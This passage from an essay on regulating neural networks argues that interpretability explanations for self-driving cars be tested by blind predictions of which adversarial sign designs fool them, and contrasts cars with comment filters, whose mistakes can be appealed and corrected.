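Networks have millions of weights or more, and may never be fully explained. Regulators who required a complete explanation might therefore never approve one, but if they accepted a partial explanation, they might approve a system because of a convincing account of a small part of it.

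Partial explanations can still be useful. A mechanic can know that a worn belt will snap without a theory of combustion. But treating a partial explanation as complete is dangerous, and this has already happened on a small scale. Furniturewala and Zubiaga were right about which attention heads mattered to the attack on their Jigsaw classifiers, but those heads also helped catch ordinary abuse.

A sensible rule would credit an explanation only for the predictions it gets right. An explanation that correctly predicts failures caused by small stickers supports a claim about small stickers, but the company needs other evidence for projected images.

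### What an account would have to predict

Such a rule needs a test that an explanation could fail, and the obvious one is to predict failures before anyone observes them. One team would study the network and predict which of, say, 200 new sign designs will fool the car. A second team, which doesn't know the predictions, would print the signs and drive the car past them.

Anyone with the weights can already find failures by following the gradient, and can run the network on each adversarial design to see how it responds. To be useful, an explanation of why networks fail also has to predict something these methods miss, such as which designs will keep working after the next software update, or which will transfer to a car whose weights only the company has.

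For safety, the designs on the "won't fool it" list matter most. If the list has 150 designs and none of them fools the car, the testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate among similar designs is below about 2%. But an attacker doesn't choose designs at random, so this estimate has the same problem as one based on road miles. The second team should therefore include people who have read the account and are trying to find a design that it wrongly predicts won't fool the car.

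A repair based on the account must be tested the same way, with new attacks on the repaired network and a check on ordinary inputs. Someone outside the company must also be able to repeat the work. Trade secrecy doesn't entirely prevent this, because Regulation 155 already gives authorities confidential access to protected information they need for their checks.

No published account of a car's network comes near this standard, so making it an entry requirement would effectively ban the functions it applied to. It could be used now to score claims that companies choose to put in a safety case. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA welcomed the UN rules but called them the beginning of an evolving framework and not a "definitive validation" of the technology. The amendments due by 2029 would be a natural place to add the standard.

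### A filter's mistake can be reversed

The argument is much weaker for text. If a filter wrongly removes a comment, its author can appeal. The Digital Services Act gives users of larger platforms at least six months to complain, and the platforms can't use software alone to decide those complaints. If a new misspelling gets past the filter, the operator can block it everywhere within hours by adding it to a list, and can also remove the abuse that got through. A carmaker can also send out an update quickly, but the update can't undo a crash that has already happened.

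Testing is also more informative for a comment filter than for a self-driving car. A platform can have people check 10,000 of its filter's decisions, and if 1% are wrong, it will know the error rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. People try to evade comment filters every day, so a random sample of real comments includes real attacks, whereas a sample of real driving includes almost none. If the platform also checks the comments its filter let through, it can measure how well the filter handles real attacks and keep measuring as they change. It therefore has much less need for a theory to predict what might happen.

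Quick correction depends on someone being there to make it. The Australian student accused of using AI had a right of appeal but waited six months to be cleared, and a threat that stays online overnight may have done its damage by morning. Cars also differ in whether someone can correct a mistake in time. Alagarswamy and colleagues assumed that their traffic sign assistant could not take control of the vehicle, and a driver can notice and ignore a wrong speed limit on a dashboard. That assistant is more like a comment filter than a robotaxi in how much proof it should need.
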